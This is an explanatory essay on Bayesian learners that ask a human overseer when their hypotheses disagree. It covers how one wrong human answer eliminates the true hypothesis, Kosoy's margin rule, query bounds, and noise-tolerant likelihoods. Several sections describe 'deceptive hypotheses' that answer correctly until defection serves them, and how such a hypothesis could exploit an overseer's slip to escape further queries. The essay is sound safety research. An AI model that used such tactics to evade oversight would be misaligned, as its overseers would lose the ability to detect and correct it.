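# How wrong answers from a human overseer change a Bayesian learner's hypothesis weights

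## The learner, the human and the hypothesis weights

A Bayesian learner with a human overseer is a program that acts on its own when it is sure enough of the answer and otherwise asks a person. It holds a set of hypotheses, each a rule that gives an answer, or a probability for each possible answer, to every question the learner may face. Each hypothesis has a weight between 0 and 1 that expresses the learner's credence in it, and the weights add up to 1. When a question comes in, the learner computes the answer from each hypothesis it is still considering. If the answers agree, it acts on them. If they differ, it asks the human (a disagreement-triggered query), acts on the reply and adjusts the weights.

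AI safety researchers have proposed learners of this type for settings where one wrong action may cause irreparable harm. These proposals rely on the human's answers and assume that one hypothesis in the set, the true hypothesis or h*, gives the correct answer to every question. Their guarantees hold only while h* has enough weight. A human answer is mislabeled if it differs from the answer h* gives. Each mislabeled answer is evidence against h*, and in the simplest version of the learner, a single one removes h* permanently.

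### Bayes' rule on a finite set

Suppose the learner starts with N hypotheses and gives each hypothesis h a prior weight w(h). The prior weight of h* is w*. The designer does not know which hypothesis is h*, but claims to know a number δ such that w* is at least δ. Now the human answers y to a question x. The probability that h gave to this answer, written P(y | x, h), is the likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by its likelihood and rescales:

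new w(h) = w(h) · P(y | x, h) / Σ w(g) · P(y | x, g), with the sum running over all hypotheses g.

A set of hypotheses whose weights follow this rule is a Bayesian mixture.

In many proposals, each hypothesis predicts one answer with certainty, so the likelihood is 1 for that answer and 0 for every other. With a deterministic likelihood like this, Bayes' rule only deletes hypotheses and rescales the rest. Suppose three hypotheses have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first and third predict "yes" and the second predicts "no". If the human answers "yes", multiplying each weight by its likelihood gives 0.5, 0 and 0.2. Dividing these by their sum, 0.7, gives new weights of about 0.71, 0 and 0.29. The ratio of the first weight to the third is still 5 to 2.

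Learning theorists call the surviving set the version space. The halving algorithm, which Littlestone used in 1988 to prove limits on mistakes, predicts by majority vote over the version space (*Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs*, 2024). Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of N. With a million hypotheses, the algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) repeats this standard argument before showing where it fails.

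### Query bounds and error bounds

Nineteen mistakes may be few for a spam filter, but they are too many for a surgical robot. The halving algorithm also learns the correct answer after every prediction, whereas a learner with an overseer learns it only when it asks. A query bound limits how often such a learner asks the human, and an error bound limits how often it acts wrongly without asking.

Preventing a learner from making errors can require it to abstain much more often. In the KWIK model ("knows what it knows"), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2008, a learner may reply "don't know" but must be right whenever it predicts. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes how to turn a KWIK learner that abstains at most B times into one that errs at most B times, by making it guess instead of abstaining. But a learner that makes few errors can't always be turned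 into a KWIK learner that rarely abstains. Suppose exactly one string of n bits is positive. A learner that always guesses "negative" errs once, but one that must be certain may first have to see 2^n − 1 examples, which is over a million for n = 20. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) notes that Sayedi and colleagues later relaxed the KWIK model by allowing a fixed number of wrong predictions.

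The simplest overseen learner asks the human whenever its hypotheses disagree, however little weight the dissenting ones have. If the human is always right, h* survives every query, so whenever the hypotheses are unanimous they agree with h*, and the error bound is zero. For the query bound, let the learner first discard all hypotheses with a prior weight below δ. At most 1/δ remain, each query removes at least one of them, and h* stays, so there are at most 1/δ − 1 queries. The designer needs a cut-off α, the relative weight below which a hypothesis no longer counts, only when the likelihood is not deterministic, because weights then shrink without reaching zero.

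### Why disagreement should trigger a query

If a set of hypotheses includes every program up to a certain length, some of those programs simulate agents with goals of their own. Such an agent could answer correctly while doing so keeps its hypothesis's weight high, then answer wrongly when a wrong answer serves its goals. A hypothesis that behaves this way is a deceptive hypothesis, and the total prior weight of all such hypotheses is the deceptive mass, m. Data from before the first wrong answer cannot distinguish a deceptive hypothesis from h*, because the two have given the same answers up to that point.

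A deceptive hypothesis can do harm only when its answer differs from that of h*. If h* is still among the hypotheses the learner considers, this disagreement triggers a query to the human. The human's answer contradicts the deceptive hypothesis, whose weight falls to zero before the learner has acted on it. Michael Cohen made this argument the core of his post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In the discussion below the post, he added that a deceptive hypothesis with n times the weight of the truth still takes one query to stop, not n.

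Many deceptive hypotheses can take many queries, though. A commenter in the same discussion gave a hard case with N equally weighted hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one day, unknown in advance, all the bad hypotheses imply the same catastrophic act, and only the true one implies a different act. On each of the other days, a single bad hypothesis differs from the rest, which all imply the correct act. Apart from the hypotheses that earlier queries have removed, the learner sees the same pattern every day, with one hypothesis disagreeing with all the others, so it has to query the human every time. The number of queries then grows in proportion to 1/w*, rather than to the logarithm of 1/w* as one would hope. The commenter guessed that w* for a realistic model of a person could be below 2^(−10^14).

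### Kosoy's rule

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replied in 2021 with a rule that uses a known limit on the deceptive mass to let the learner ask less often. (She writes ε for m.) The questions have two answers, 0 and 1, and all hypotheses are deterministic. The learner discards every hypothesis with prior weight below δ and then treats each question as follows.

1. Add up the prior weights of all unfalsified hypotheses that answer 0, and call the sum p0. Unfalsified means that no human answer so far has contradicted the hypothesis. Do the same for answer 1, and call the sum p1.
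2. If p0 is greater than p1 + m, or if p1 is zero, answer 0.
3. If p1 is greater than p0 + m, or if p0 is zero, answer 1.
4. Otherwise ask the human, and strike out every hypothesis that gave the other answer.

The margin m prevents the deceptive hypotheses from swinging a decision. Suppose m is 0.10, p0 is 0.40 and p1 is 0.25. Even if all the deceptive weight supports 0, the honest hypotheses for 0 still weigh 0.30, which is more than the total weight for 1, so the learner can answer 0 without knowing which hypotheses are deceptive. If p1 is 0.32 instead, the lead is only 0.08, and the learner asks the human because deceptive hypotheses might account for all of it.

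The sums use prior weights, before any rescaling. A deceptive hypothesis survives queries by answering them correctly, so the deceptive mass may stay at m while the total weight shrinks. The required lead then grows relative to the surviving weight. Once the unfalsified hypotheses together weigh no more than m, no lead can be large enough, and the learner asks at every disagreement, like the plain learner above.

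Kosoy rests the safety of the rule on four assumptions. The first two are that the prior weight of h* is at least a known δ and that the deceptive mass is at most a known m. She concedes that neither figure is easy to determine. The third is that any predictor built only from non-deceptive hypotheses is safe, which she calls plausible but would like to see formally justified. The fourth is that replacing a safe action with a query to the human never makes the situation unsafe, an assumption she says "can and should be questioned".

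The argument relies mainly on the third and fourth assumptions. When one side leads by more than m, the learner gives the answer that the non-deceptive hypotheses alone would have given, which is safe under the third assumption. The fourth covers cases where those hypotheses would have acted but the learner asks instead. The third assumption concerns a whole predictor rather than single hypotheses because steps from different harmless hypotheses can add up to a dangerous sequence. For this reason, in another comment, Kosoy rejected as cheating the weaker assumption that each step taken from some harmless hypothesis is harmless.

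A safe answer can still be wrong. Suppose h* weighs 0.30, harmless but mistaken hypotheses weigh 0.60, and m is 0.10. If h* answers 1 to a question and all the mistaken hypotheses answer 0, then 0 leads by at least 0.20, even if every deceptive hypothesis also answers 1. The learner therefore answers 0, which is wrong. Because it does not ask, it receives no correction and will repeat the error whenever the question returns. Kosoy's rule bounds the number of queries but not the number of wrong answers, and it relies on the third assumption to make such errors tolerable. The plain learner would not make them, because it asks at any disagreement.

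### Deriving the query bound

Let S = p0 + p1 be the total prior weight of the unfalsified hypotheses, which is at most 1 at the start. The learner asks only if the two sides differ in weight by no more than m, so each side weighs at least (S − m)/2. The human's answer removes one side entirely, leaving a weight of at most (S + m)/2. The excess of S over m therefore falls by at least half with every query. After about log2(1/m) queries, the excess is at most m, so S is at most 2m.

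From that point halving gives no further guarantee, because the two sides may be very unequal and still differ by less than m. A query may then remove just one hypothesis. Each remaining hypothesis weighs at least δ and together they weigh at most 2m, so there are at most 2m/δ of them. One of these is h*, which is never removed if the human answers correctly. The total number of queries is therefore at most about log2(1/m) + 2m/δ. Kosoy omits the constants and states the bound as order log(1/m) + m/δ.

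For m = 2^−10 and δ = 2^−20, the halving phase takes at most 10 queries and the one-by-one phase at most 2,047. The plain learner's bound for the same δ is 1,048,575. Kosoy's bound is lower because the hypotheses are mostly honest in the halving phase, and a disagreement close enough to trigger a query then also removes about half the weight. In the hard case with N hypotheses, nearly all the weight is deceptive, so m is close to 1 and Kosoy's bound is again of order N.

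The outcome then depends on the ratio m/δ. The commenter who devised the hard case accepted that the rule settles the query count for deterministic humans, but gave significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more. Cohen doubted this. A deceptive program must compute the truth and also decide when to depart from it, so he expected the part that computes the truth to be a shorter program, which a prior favoring short programs would weight more heavily. The commenter replied that a part is not always simpler than the whole, because a short program may find the truth by running a reasoner that works it out, and that reasoner may be the source of the deception. Kosoy granted that deceptive hypotheses could be much shorter than truthful ones and sketched a different prior to cancel this advantage. Nobody in the exchange proved a limit on the ratio.

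The commenter raised two further difficulties. First, practical learning systems tend to run one hypothesis at a time, much as training a neural network yields one network, and running m/δ of them at once could multiply the computation needed for each answer by that factor. Second, if many systems follow the same rule, they might all stop and wait for their humans at the same time, which would cast doubt on Kosoy's fourth assumption.

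### Copying the human or learning the correct answer

In Kosoy's sketch, each hypothesis predicts what the user will do. This is the same as predicting the correct answer unless the user makes a mistake.

Suppose a doctor oversees a dosing system and, once in 200 prescriptions, types 50 mg instead of 5 mg. An imitator, a learner whose target is the doctor's own behavior, should converge on a hypothesis that gives 5 mg a probability of 0.995 and 50 mg a probability of 0.005. The error is part of the behavior being copied, so a perfect imitator makes it at the same rate. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator of this kind, designed for demonstrators who act partly at random.

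A learner of correct answers aims instead for the hypothesis that gives 5 mg each time. For this learner, the reply "50 mg" is a mislabeled answer, and the doctor's actual error rate, p, is 0.005. The learner might eventually do better than the doctor, but unlike the imitator, it needs an assumption about how human answers relate to correct ones. The reply "50 mg" is consistent both with a world in which 50 mg is right and with one in which 5 mg is right and the doctor mistyped. To work out how much more probable the reply makes the first world, the learner needs an assumed error rate, η, or some substitute for it. Using a deterministic likelihood amounts to setting η to zero.

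An imitator's guarantee is relative to the human, and the same holds for recent work on agents that ask a mentor for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) study an agent that receives an input in each of T rounds and either acts or asks. An action's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it in all T rounds. The agent never sees payoffs and learns only from the mentor's actions. Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference because it is hard to compute in complex environments. Their agent relies on local generalization, the assumption that an action the mentor took for one input is nearly as good for a similar input, and asks when an input is unlike those it has asked about before.

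The problem has no solution in general, because an agent that asks for help in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero will, in some environments, cause a catastrophe with probability approaching 1, even though the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, the agent's total regret and its rate of asking both go to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also collect reward in an environment without resets. For inputs with n dimensions, its bounds on regret and on the number of queries grow roughly as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), which is only slightly slower than T when n is large.

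Regret in both papers is the gap between the mentor's performance and the agent's. Suppose the mentor has a 0.999 chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round. The mentor's chance of avoiding it over 1,000 rounds is then about 37 percent, and an agent with zero regret may do no better. The theorems permit a suboptimal mentor because the mentor's errors lower the standard the agent is compared with and leave its regret unchanged. Plaut and colleagues require only that the mentor's payoff never fall below some positive number, but they advise that high-stakes applications use a mentor who is almost always safe.

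The mentor in these papers also follows a fixed policy that assigns one action to each input. A mistake the mentor makes every time fits this description and becomes part of the target. A slip the mentor would not repeat fits only if the policy class contains a function with that one exception. If the slip is serious, it also violates local generalization, because the same action would be bad for all the neighboring inputs.

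## How one wrong answer removes the true hypothesis

With a deterministic likelihood, the true hypothesis h* keeps a nonzero weight only while the human's answers are correct. The first wrong answer has likelihood 0 under h*, so Bayes' rule reduces the weight of h* to 0.

If the human's wrong answer has a likelihood of 0 under the true hypothesis h*, the weight of h* falls to 0, however large it was. Suppose h* has a weight of 0.999 and its only rival has 0.001. The learner asks a question on which they disagree, and the human answers wrongly. Multiplying each weight by the likelihood of that answer gives 0.999 × 0 = 0 and 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, and dividing by their sum gives the rival a weight of 1. Statisticians advise against giving a possible hypothesis a prior of exactly 0, since no evidence could then raise it. The prior of h* was above 0 here, but a likelihood of 0 has the same effect.

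Later evidence cannot repair the damage. After t answers, the weight of a hypothesis h is proportional to

w(h) · P(y₁ | x₁, h) · P(y₂ | x₂, h) · … · P(yₜ | xₜ, h).

Cohen and colleagues define their imitator's weights by a product of the same form, so one zero factor makes the whole product zero. A single wrong answer therefore sets the weight of h* to zero, even after a thousand correct answers, and later correct answers can't restore it because they only multiply it by 1.

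Correcting the answer later does not restore h*. If the human notices the mistake and gives the correct answer to the same question, the learner eliminates every hypothesis that predicted the wrong one, and those are the only hypotheses it has left. To bring h* back, the designer would have to delete the wrong answer from the data and recompute all the weights from the prior, which requires knowing which answer was wrong.

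The original method already had this weakness. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, presented a procedure that eliminates every candidate rule that conflicts with a new example and never has to backtrack. He discussed it in the context of Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, says that "just one misclassified example can throw off the whole system". The lecture notes *Concept Learning* specify that the first incorrect example eliminates the target concept, here called h*.

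### An example with four hypotheses

Four hypotheses answer a series of questions with 0 or 1, and the correct answer is always 0. T is the true hypothesis, with a prior weight of 1/8. A has 1/2, B has 1/4 and C has 1/8. A gives 1 on question 2, B on questions 1 and 3, and C on questions 1 and 6. All other answers are 0. The learner asks the human whenever the surviving hypotheses disagree, and the human makes one mistake, on question 1.

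| Question | T | A | B | C | What happens | Weights of T, A, B, C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The learner asks; the human wrongly answers 1 | 0, 0, 2/3, 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | B and C agree; the learner answers 0 | 0, 0, 2/3, 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | The learner asks; the human answers 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The learner answers 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
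| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | The learner answers 1 without asking | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The wrong answer to question 1 eliminates T and A, which together held 5/8 of the weight. B and C keep their ratio of 2 to 1, so their weights rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. They disagree on question 3, and the human's correct answer eliminates B. C now holds all the weight, so the learner stops querying the human and acts on C's wrong answer to question 6.

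The correct answer to question 3 contributed to this by removing B. B gives 0 on question 6, which differs from C's answer, so the learner would have asked the human if B had still been in the set. T was already out, so no remaining hypothesis differed from C on that question.

If the human had answered question 1 correctly, the learner would have eliminated B and C immediately, leaving T with a weight of 1/5 and A with 4/5. The learner would then have queried the human on question 2, and the answer would have removed A. T would have been the only hypothesis left, and the learner would have made no errors from then on. Both histories contain two queries, so an observer who only counted queries could not tell them apart.

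If question 1 comes up again, C still gives 1, and the learner acts on that wrong answer without asking the overseer. The same happens with any wrong answer from the overseer, because only the hypotheses that predicted it remain, and they all give it again when the question is repeated.

### Which hypotheses gain

The weight that h* loses goes to the hypotheses that predicted the wrong answer. If they held a share s of the weight before the query, each of their weights grows by a factor of 1/s. In the example, s was 3/8, so the weights of B and C grew by a factor of 8/3. The plain learner queries the human no matter how small s is. A hypothesis with a weight of one in a million can trigger a query by predicting a different answer from all the others, and if the human mistakenly gives the answer it predicted, it becomes the learner's only hypothesis.

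Every wrong answer favors at least one surviving false hypothesis, as long as the true hypothesis, h*, also survives and only two answers are possible. The learner asks a question only when the surviving hypotheses disagree about the answer. Since h* predicts the right answer, at least one other must predict the wrong one.

A hypothesis may predict the human's wrong answers because it shares the human's misconception. In the dosing system described earlier, a hypothesis that confuses two drugs with similar names gives the wrong dose on the same prescriptions as a doctor who confuses them. A hypothesis may also contain a good model of the doctor and predict that the doctor will mistakenly answer "50 mg" for a prescription at the end of a long shift. Among Kosoy's deterministic hypotheses about the user, only a hypothesis that predicts every slip can keep its weight. In the discussion below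 *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, she listed determinism as a simplifying assumption and expected that removing it would be mostly a technical complication.

A deceptive hypothesis with a good enough model of the human could exploit a wrong answer to eliminate the true hypothesis, h*. It must make its prediction before the human replies, so if it predicts an error and the human answers correctly, the learner deletes it. If the human errs 1 percent of the time, a blind guess fails 99 times in 100. But a successful guess removes the only hypothesis certain to disagree with every later wrong answer. The learner can then catch the deception only if another surviving hypothesis happens to disagree at the right moment, and all of the survivors were wrong on this same question.

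### What the learner does afterwards

Once h* is eliminated, the remaining hypotheses may agree on a wrong answer, as happened on question 6, when only C was left. The learner then acts on that answer with full confidence, without asking the overseer. A stopping rule can make this error permanent. The enumeration algorithm in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* is the plain learner with such a rule. It stops when one hypothesis remains and returns it, so in the example it would stop after question 3 and return C. *Concept Learning* likewise takes convergence on a single hypothesis as proof that the target has been learned exactly, which is true only under the notes' stated condition that the examples contain no errors.

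The remaining hypotheses may also continue to disagree. The learner then keeps asking the human, and it acts correctly on those questions whenever the human answers correctly, so it appears to be working properly. If the set of hypotheses is finite, the disagreement must eventually end, because wrong answers eliminate hypotheses just as correct ones do. After the mislabeled answer, the bound on errors no longer holds but the bound on queries still does, so a falling query rate is not evidence that the learner has found the true hypothesis.

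If no hypothesis survives, every product in Bayes' rule is zero and so is their sum. Rescaling then requires dividing zero by zero, which is undefined, so a program will stop or return something that is not a number. This is the only outcome that makes a problem obvious. Riddle (1999) lists it in her lecture notes as a way to detect "errors or bad representation", but it does not distinguish a mislabeled answer from a hypothesis set that never contained h*.

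In an example from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a learner assumes that a user chooses articles by a fixed combination of conditions. After five articles, two hypotheses remain: the user reads all articles about crime, or all articles about crime that are not local. The user then reads an article about music, not crime, which rules out both hypotheses. The textbook concludes that the right rule was never in the set. But the learner would also have ruled out both hypotheses if the user had opened the article by accident.

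Worse, a learner that asks only when its hypotheses disagree never gets this alarm if its questions have two possible answers. Some remaining hypotheses predicted 0 and others predicted 1, so at least one survives whichever answer the human gives. The set empties only when the human gives an answer that no remaining hypothesis predicted. This can happen when the human gives a third answer, such as "500 mg" where the hypotheses were divided between 5 and 50, or answers a question on which the hypotheses agreed. A designer could make the second case possible by having the human check some of the decisions the learner makes without asking. In the example, checking question 4 or 5 would have found no conflict, but checking question 6 would have contradicted C and emptied the set.

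### The chance that the true hypothesis survives

As long as h* is in the set, a query removes it exactly when the human's answer is wrong. Let each answer be wrong with probability p, independently of the others. (Real slips often cluster, and then the arithmetic differs.) The chance that h* survives one query is 1 − p, the chance that it survives two is (1 − p)², and the chance that it survives Q queries is

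(1 − p)^Q.

If p is 1 percent, h* has a 90 percent chance of surviving 10 queries, a 50 percent chance of surviving 69, a 37 percent chance of surviving 100, and a less than 1 percent chance of surviving 500.

The prior weight of h* does not appear in the formula and matters only through Q, the number of queries the learner would make if the human never answered wrongly. For the four hypotheses above, Q is 2, and T survives with probability of about 98 percent. If T survives both queries, it is the only hypothesis left, so the learner stops asking and no later wrong answer can remove it.

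A learner that receives a label after every question does not have this protection. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* describes an algorithm that tolerates k wrong predictions so that it can abstain less often, at most (k + 1) · N^(1/(k+1)) times. For N = 1,000,000 hypotheses and k = 1, that is 2,000 abstentions instead of 999,999. But the algorithm receives a label in every round and deletes every hypothesis the label contradicts. The exponent in the survival formula is therefore the number of rounds until one hypothesis remains, which the bound on abstentions does not limit.

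The plain learner makes at most 1/δ − 1 queries, so the true hypothesis survives with probability at least (1 − p)^(1/δ − 1), or roughly e^(−p/δ) when p and δ are small. This guarantee is weak unless the human's error rate, p, is well below δ. The table shows how accurate the human must be for various numbers of queries.

| Learner | Queries | Chance that h* survives if p = 1% | Error rate that gives h* a 99% chance |
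|---|---|---|---|
| The four hypotheses above | 2 | 98% | 1 in 200 |
| A million hypotheses, each query removing half | 20 | 82% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Kosoy's rule, m = 2^−10 and δ = 2^−20 | at most 2,057 | at least 1 in a billion | 1 in 205,000 |
| The plain learner, δ = 2^−20 | at most 1,048,575 | no useful guarantee | 1 in 104 million |

The last two rows use upper limits on the number of queries, so they show what a designer could guarantee, not what would usually happen. Still, the human has more chances to remove h* with a wrong answer when the learning problem is harder. If δ is low, the designer must keep many hypotheses, and if these deviate from h* one at a time, each deviation requires a query.

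The row with a million hypotheses is close to the best case, because it assumes that every question splits the survivors evenly. In *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, Nowak (2009) studies a learner that always chooses the question with the most even split available, which may still be uneven. Under the most favorable conditions in Nowak's theorem, each query is guaranteed to remove only a third of the remaining hypotheses, so narrowing a million down to one may take 35 queries. At the same error rate, h* survives that many queries with a probability of 70 percent. A learner with an overseer cannot choose its questions.

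Nowak also analyzes a simple defense, which is to ask the human each question R times and eliminate hypotheses based on the majority answer. For 20 questions and an error rate p of 1 percent, the paper's bound requires 32 repetitions to give h* a 99 percent chance of surviving. The bound is loose, since with only three repetitions the majority is wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, about 0.0003, and h* survives all 20 questions with a probability of 99.4 percent. This takes 60 answers instead of 20. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent across repetitions, but a doctor who has misread the name of a drug will probably misread it all three times.

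### The same zero in a published example

Cohen and colleagues illustrate their imitator with a travel agency employee who finds restaurants for three demanding clients. For each request, she sends four True or False values for whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties, and an Instagram-friendly look. Each model of her behavior assigns a probability of True of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 to each of the 12 combinations of client and feature, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, models.

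Because the features are independent, the learner can keep a separate set of weights for each one. Cohen and colleagues print these weights, as logarithms to base 2, for time step 1,000 of one run. In nine of the 12 rows, the entry for "True with probability 1" is minus infinity, the logarithm of zero. The employee has sent False at least once for each of those features, and a single False rules out that hypothesis. The log weight of a whole model is the sum of its 12 entries, so one entry of minus infinity eliminates the model. Only 2^9 × 3^3 = 13,824 models, less than 3 percent of the total, still have any weight.

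In this example, the zeros rule out only wrong models. An imitator is meant to copy the employee, so a model that gave probability 0 to a choice she made was wrong. For the three remaining features, the true model gives True a probability of 1.

One of these is the second client's Michelin star. The entry for 2/3 in that row is about −25.7, a weight of one in 56 million. Each True shifts the odds between 1 and 2/3 by log2(1.5), or 0.585 bits, so the entry reflects 44 Trues in a row. If the employee now sends False by mistake, the entry for 1 drops to minus infinity, however many Trues came before, and 2/3 takes over almost all the weight.

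The imaginary clients reason the same way. Each leaves the agency when its recommendations favor some other set of probabilities over the client's own by more than 100 to 1. If a client always wants a star, recommending a single restaurant without a star makes that ratio infinite, and the client leaves at once.

Cohen and colleagues' theorems assume that the set of models contains the employee's actual behavior, including her slips, which excludes this accident. If she mistypes the star once in 1,000 requests, the correct probability is 0.999, but none of the half million models assigns that value. Cohen and colleagues also note that when behavior is random, a learner can't learn by eliminating a model after a single mismatch. A model that assigned 0.999 would have had its weight multiplied by 0.001 instead of 0 after the mistyped False, and further Trues could have raised that weight again.

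## Adding an error rate to the likelihood

A designer can repair the deterministic likelihood by letting the learner treat every human answer as possibly wrong. For a yes-or-no question, the learner assumes that the human gives the wrong answer with probability η, the error rate. An answer that matches a hypothesis then has likelihood 1 − η under that hypothesis instead of 1, and an answer that contradicts it has likelihood η instead of 0. As long as η is above zero, no answer can reduce a hypothesis's weight to zero.

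Bayes' rule itself does not change. After t answers, k of which contradicted hypothesis h, the weight of h is proportional to

w(h) · η^k · (1 − η)^(t − k).

The order of the answers makes no difference. Two hypotheses that started with equal weights differ later only because the human has contradicted one more often than the other. Each answer to a question on which they disagree multiplies the odds between them by (1 − η)/η in favor of the hypothesis that gave that answer. In bits, this is the log-odds step:

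L = log2((1 − η)/η).

If η is 10 percent, L is 3.2 bits, a factor of 9. If η is 1 percent, L is 6.6 bits, a factor of 99. As η approaches zero, L grows without limit. The deterministic likelihood is the case where η is zero and L is infinite.

A query is contested between the true hypothesis h* and a rival if the two give different answers. A correct reply to a contested query moves the odds L bits toward h*, and a wrong reply moves them L bits away. With an actual error rate of p, h* therefore gains an average of (1 − 2p)L bits per contested query, which is called the drift. With p at 5 percent and η at 10 percent, the drift is 2.9 bits. A rival with a thousand times the prior weight of h* starts 10 bits ahead and loses that lead after three or four contested queries on average.

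*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) makes a similar correction by a different method. It keeps the deterministic likelihood but replaces each hypothesis with a group of copies, one for each pattern of mistakes the human might make. A wrong answer then deletes only the copies whose pattern does not include that mistake. If each copy starts with the probability of its pattern, the weight left in a group after t answers equals the product given above.

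A learner built this way has to look for disagreement between groups, because the copies of a hypothesis within a group differ only in when they predict the human will err. If a learner that chooses its own questions ignores the groups, it can ask many more questions than it needs. Golovin and colleagues give an example with n equally likely hypotheses in two groups, where a single question reveals which group contains the truth. A rule that ignores the groups and tries to delete as much weight as possible may need n/2 questions on average.

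### The four hypotheses again

In the earlier example with hypotheses T, A, B and C, one wrong answer removed T, and the learner later acted on C's wrong answer to question 6. The table shows the same run with η at 10 percent. The learner now asks whenever hypotheses with at least 5 percent of the weight disagree.

| Question | What happens | Weights of T, A, B, C afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The learner asks; the human wrongly answers 1 | 0.031, 0.125, 0.563, 0.281 |
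| 2 | A disagrees with B and C; the learner asks; the human answers 0 | 0.035, 0.016, 0.633, 0.316 |
| 3 | B disagrees with C; the learner asks; the human answers 0 | 0.080, 0.036, 0.161, 0.723 |
| 4 and 5 | All agree; the learner answers 0 | 0.080, 0.036, 0.161, 0.723 |
| 6 | C disagrees with T and B; the learner asks; the human answers 0 | 0.225, 0.100, 0.450, 0.225 |

The learner no longer accepts C's wrong answer to question 6 without asking, because B and T still have enough weight to trigger a query. It has made four queries instead of two. The human has contradicted T, B and C once each, so B leads at the end only because its prior weight was twice that of T. If question 1 comes up again, the learner asks again, and a correct reply raises T to 0.56 and cuts B to 0.125.

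The learner would still have asked on questions 1, 2, 3 and 6 if the human had answered question 1 correctly, so the human's mistake did not cause the extra queries. T would then have finished with a weight of 0.675. The deterministic learner needs only two queries in that case because it treats each correct answer as final.

After question 1, T had 3.1 percent of the weight, which is below the cut-off. If A, B and C had all given the same wrong answer to the next question, the learner would have acted on that answer without asking.

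### The chance that the true hypothesis stops counting

How likely is such a dip? Let R be a rival's weight divided by the weight of h*. A correct reply to a contested query multiplies R by η/(1 − η), and a wrong one multiplies it by (1 − η)/η. On average R is multiplied by

(1 − p) · η/(1 − η) + p · (1 − η)/η.

If p equals η, the two terms are η and 1 − η, which sum to 1. If p is smaller, the sum is below 1. Replies to uncontested queries leave R unchanged. So as long as p is at most η, the expected odds of any rival against the truth never rise.

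The same is true of the total odds against h*, which are the sum of R over all rivals, and of 1 plus that sum, which is 1 divided by the weight of h*. A quantity that is never negative and whose expected value never rises is a nonnegative supermartingale. It has at most a 1 in x chance of ever reaching x times its starting value, for the same reason that a gambler who plays only fair games and cannot borrow has at most a 1 percent chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 100. For the weight of h* to fall from w* to α, its inverse has to grow by a factor of w*/α. So the weight of h* ever falls to α with probability at most

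α/w*.

While h* stays above the cut-off, the learner acts without asking only when h* gives the same answer. The formula therefore also bounds the chance that the learner ever acts wrongly without asking. The designer knows only that w* is at least δ, so has to use α/δ. In the four-hypothesis run, α is 0.05 and w* is 1/8, which gives a weak bound of 40 percent. A cut-off of 0.00125 lowers the bound to 1 percent and would have led to the same four queries.

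This bound does not depend on the number of queries, whereas the deterministic learner's (1 − p)^Q goes to zero as Q grows. Nowak proves the supermartingale property for any sequence of questions, so the bound holds even if deceptive hypotheses influence which questions the learner asks. The error rate can vary, but each reply must have at most an η chance of being wrong, given the question and everything that came before it.

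### How many queries the learner makes

The rival's expected odds are a poor measure of how quickly h* gains weight. Suppose p and η are both 10 percent. A contested query then divides the rival's odds by 9 nine times in ten and multiplies them by 9 one time in ten. The average factor is 1, so the expected odds stay the same, even though the rival nearly always ends up with almost no weight. The expected odds don't fall because rare runs of wrong replies make the odds enormous.

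Taking the square root of the odds reduces the influence of those rare runs. In the same example, the square root shrinks to a third nine times in ten and triples one time in ten, so the average factor is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. In general, if p is at most η, the expected square root of the odds shrinks at each contested query by at least the factor

ρ = 2√(η(1 − η)),

which is below 1 whenever η is below 1/2.

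If a rival starts with odds R₀ against h*, the chance that its odds are still at least α after n contested queries is at most ρ^n · √(R₀/α). Adding up these bounds for n = 0, 1, 2, …, with each capped at 1, gives an upper bound on the expected number of contested queries the learner makes while the rival's odds are at least α. The table gives this bound for a rival that starts with the same weight as h* (R₀ = 1), with α = 0.001.

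| η | L in bits | ρ | Expected contested queries while the rival counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.20 | at most 3.3 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 0.60 | at most 9.2 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.80 | at most 20.5 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.98 | at most 219 |

If two hypotheses that count give different answers, at least one of them disagrees with h*. Every query is therefore contested for some rival that still counts, so summing the last column over all rivals bounds the total number of queries. If the likelihood were deterministic and the human always right, the figure would be 1 for each rival.

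With 2^20 equally weighted hypotheses, δ is 2^−20. For this δ, the plain learner, with its limit of about a million queries, offered no useful guarantee. With η at 1 percent and a cut-off of δ/100, h* has a 99 percent chance of never falling to the cut-off. The expected number of queries is at most 6.8 per rival, or about 7.1 million in total. If η has to be 10 percent, this upper bound rises to about 21.6 million.

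Wrong replies also cause wrong actions, which the error bound does not count. The learner acts on whatever the human replies, so a human with a 1 percent error rate would cause about 71,000 wrong actions over 7.1 million queries. Including the error rate in the likelihood limits how much those replies distort the weights, but the learner has already acted on them.

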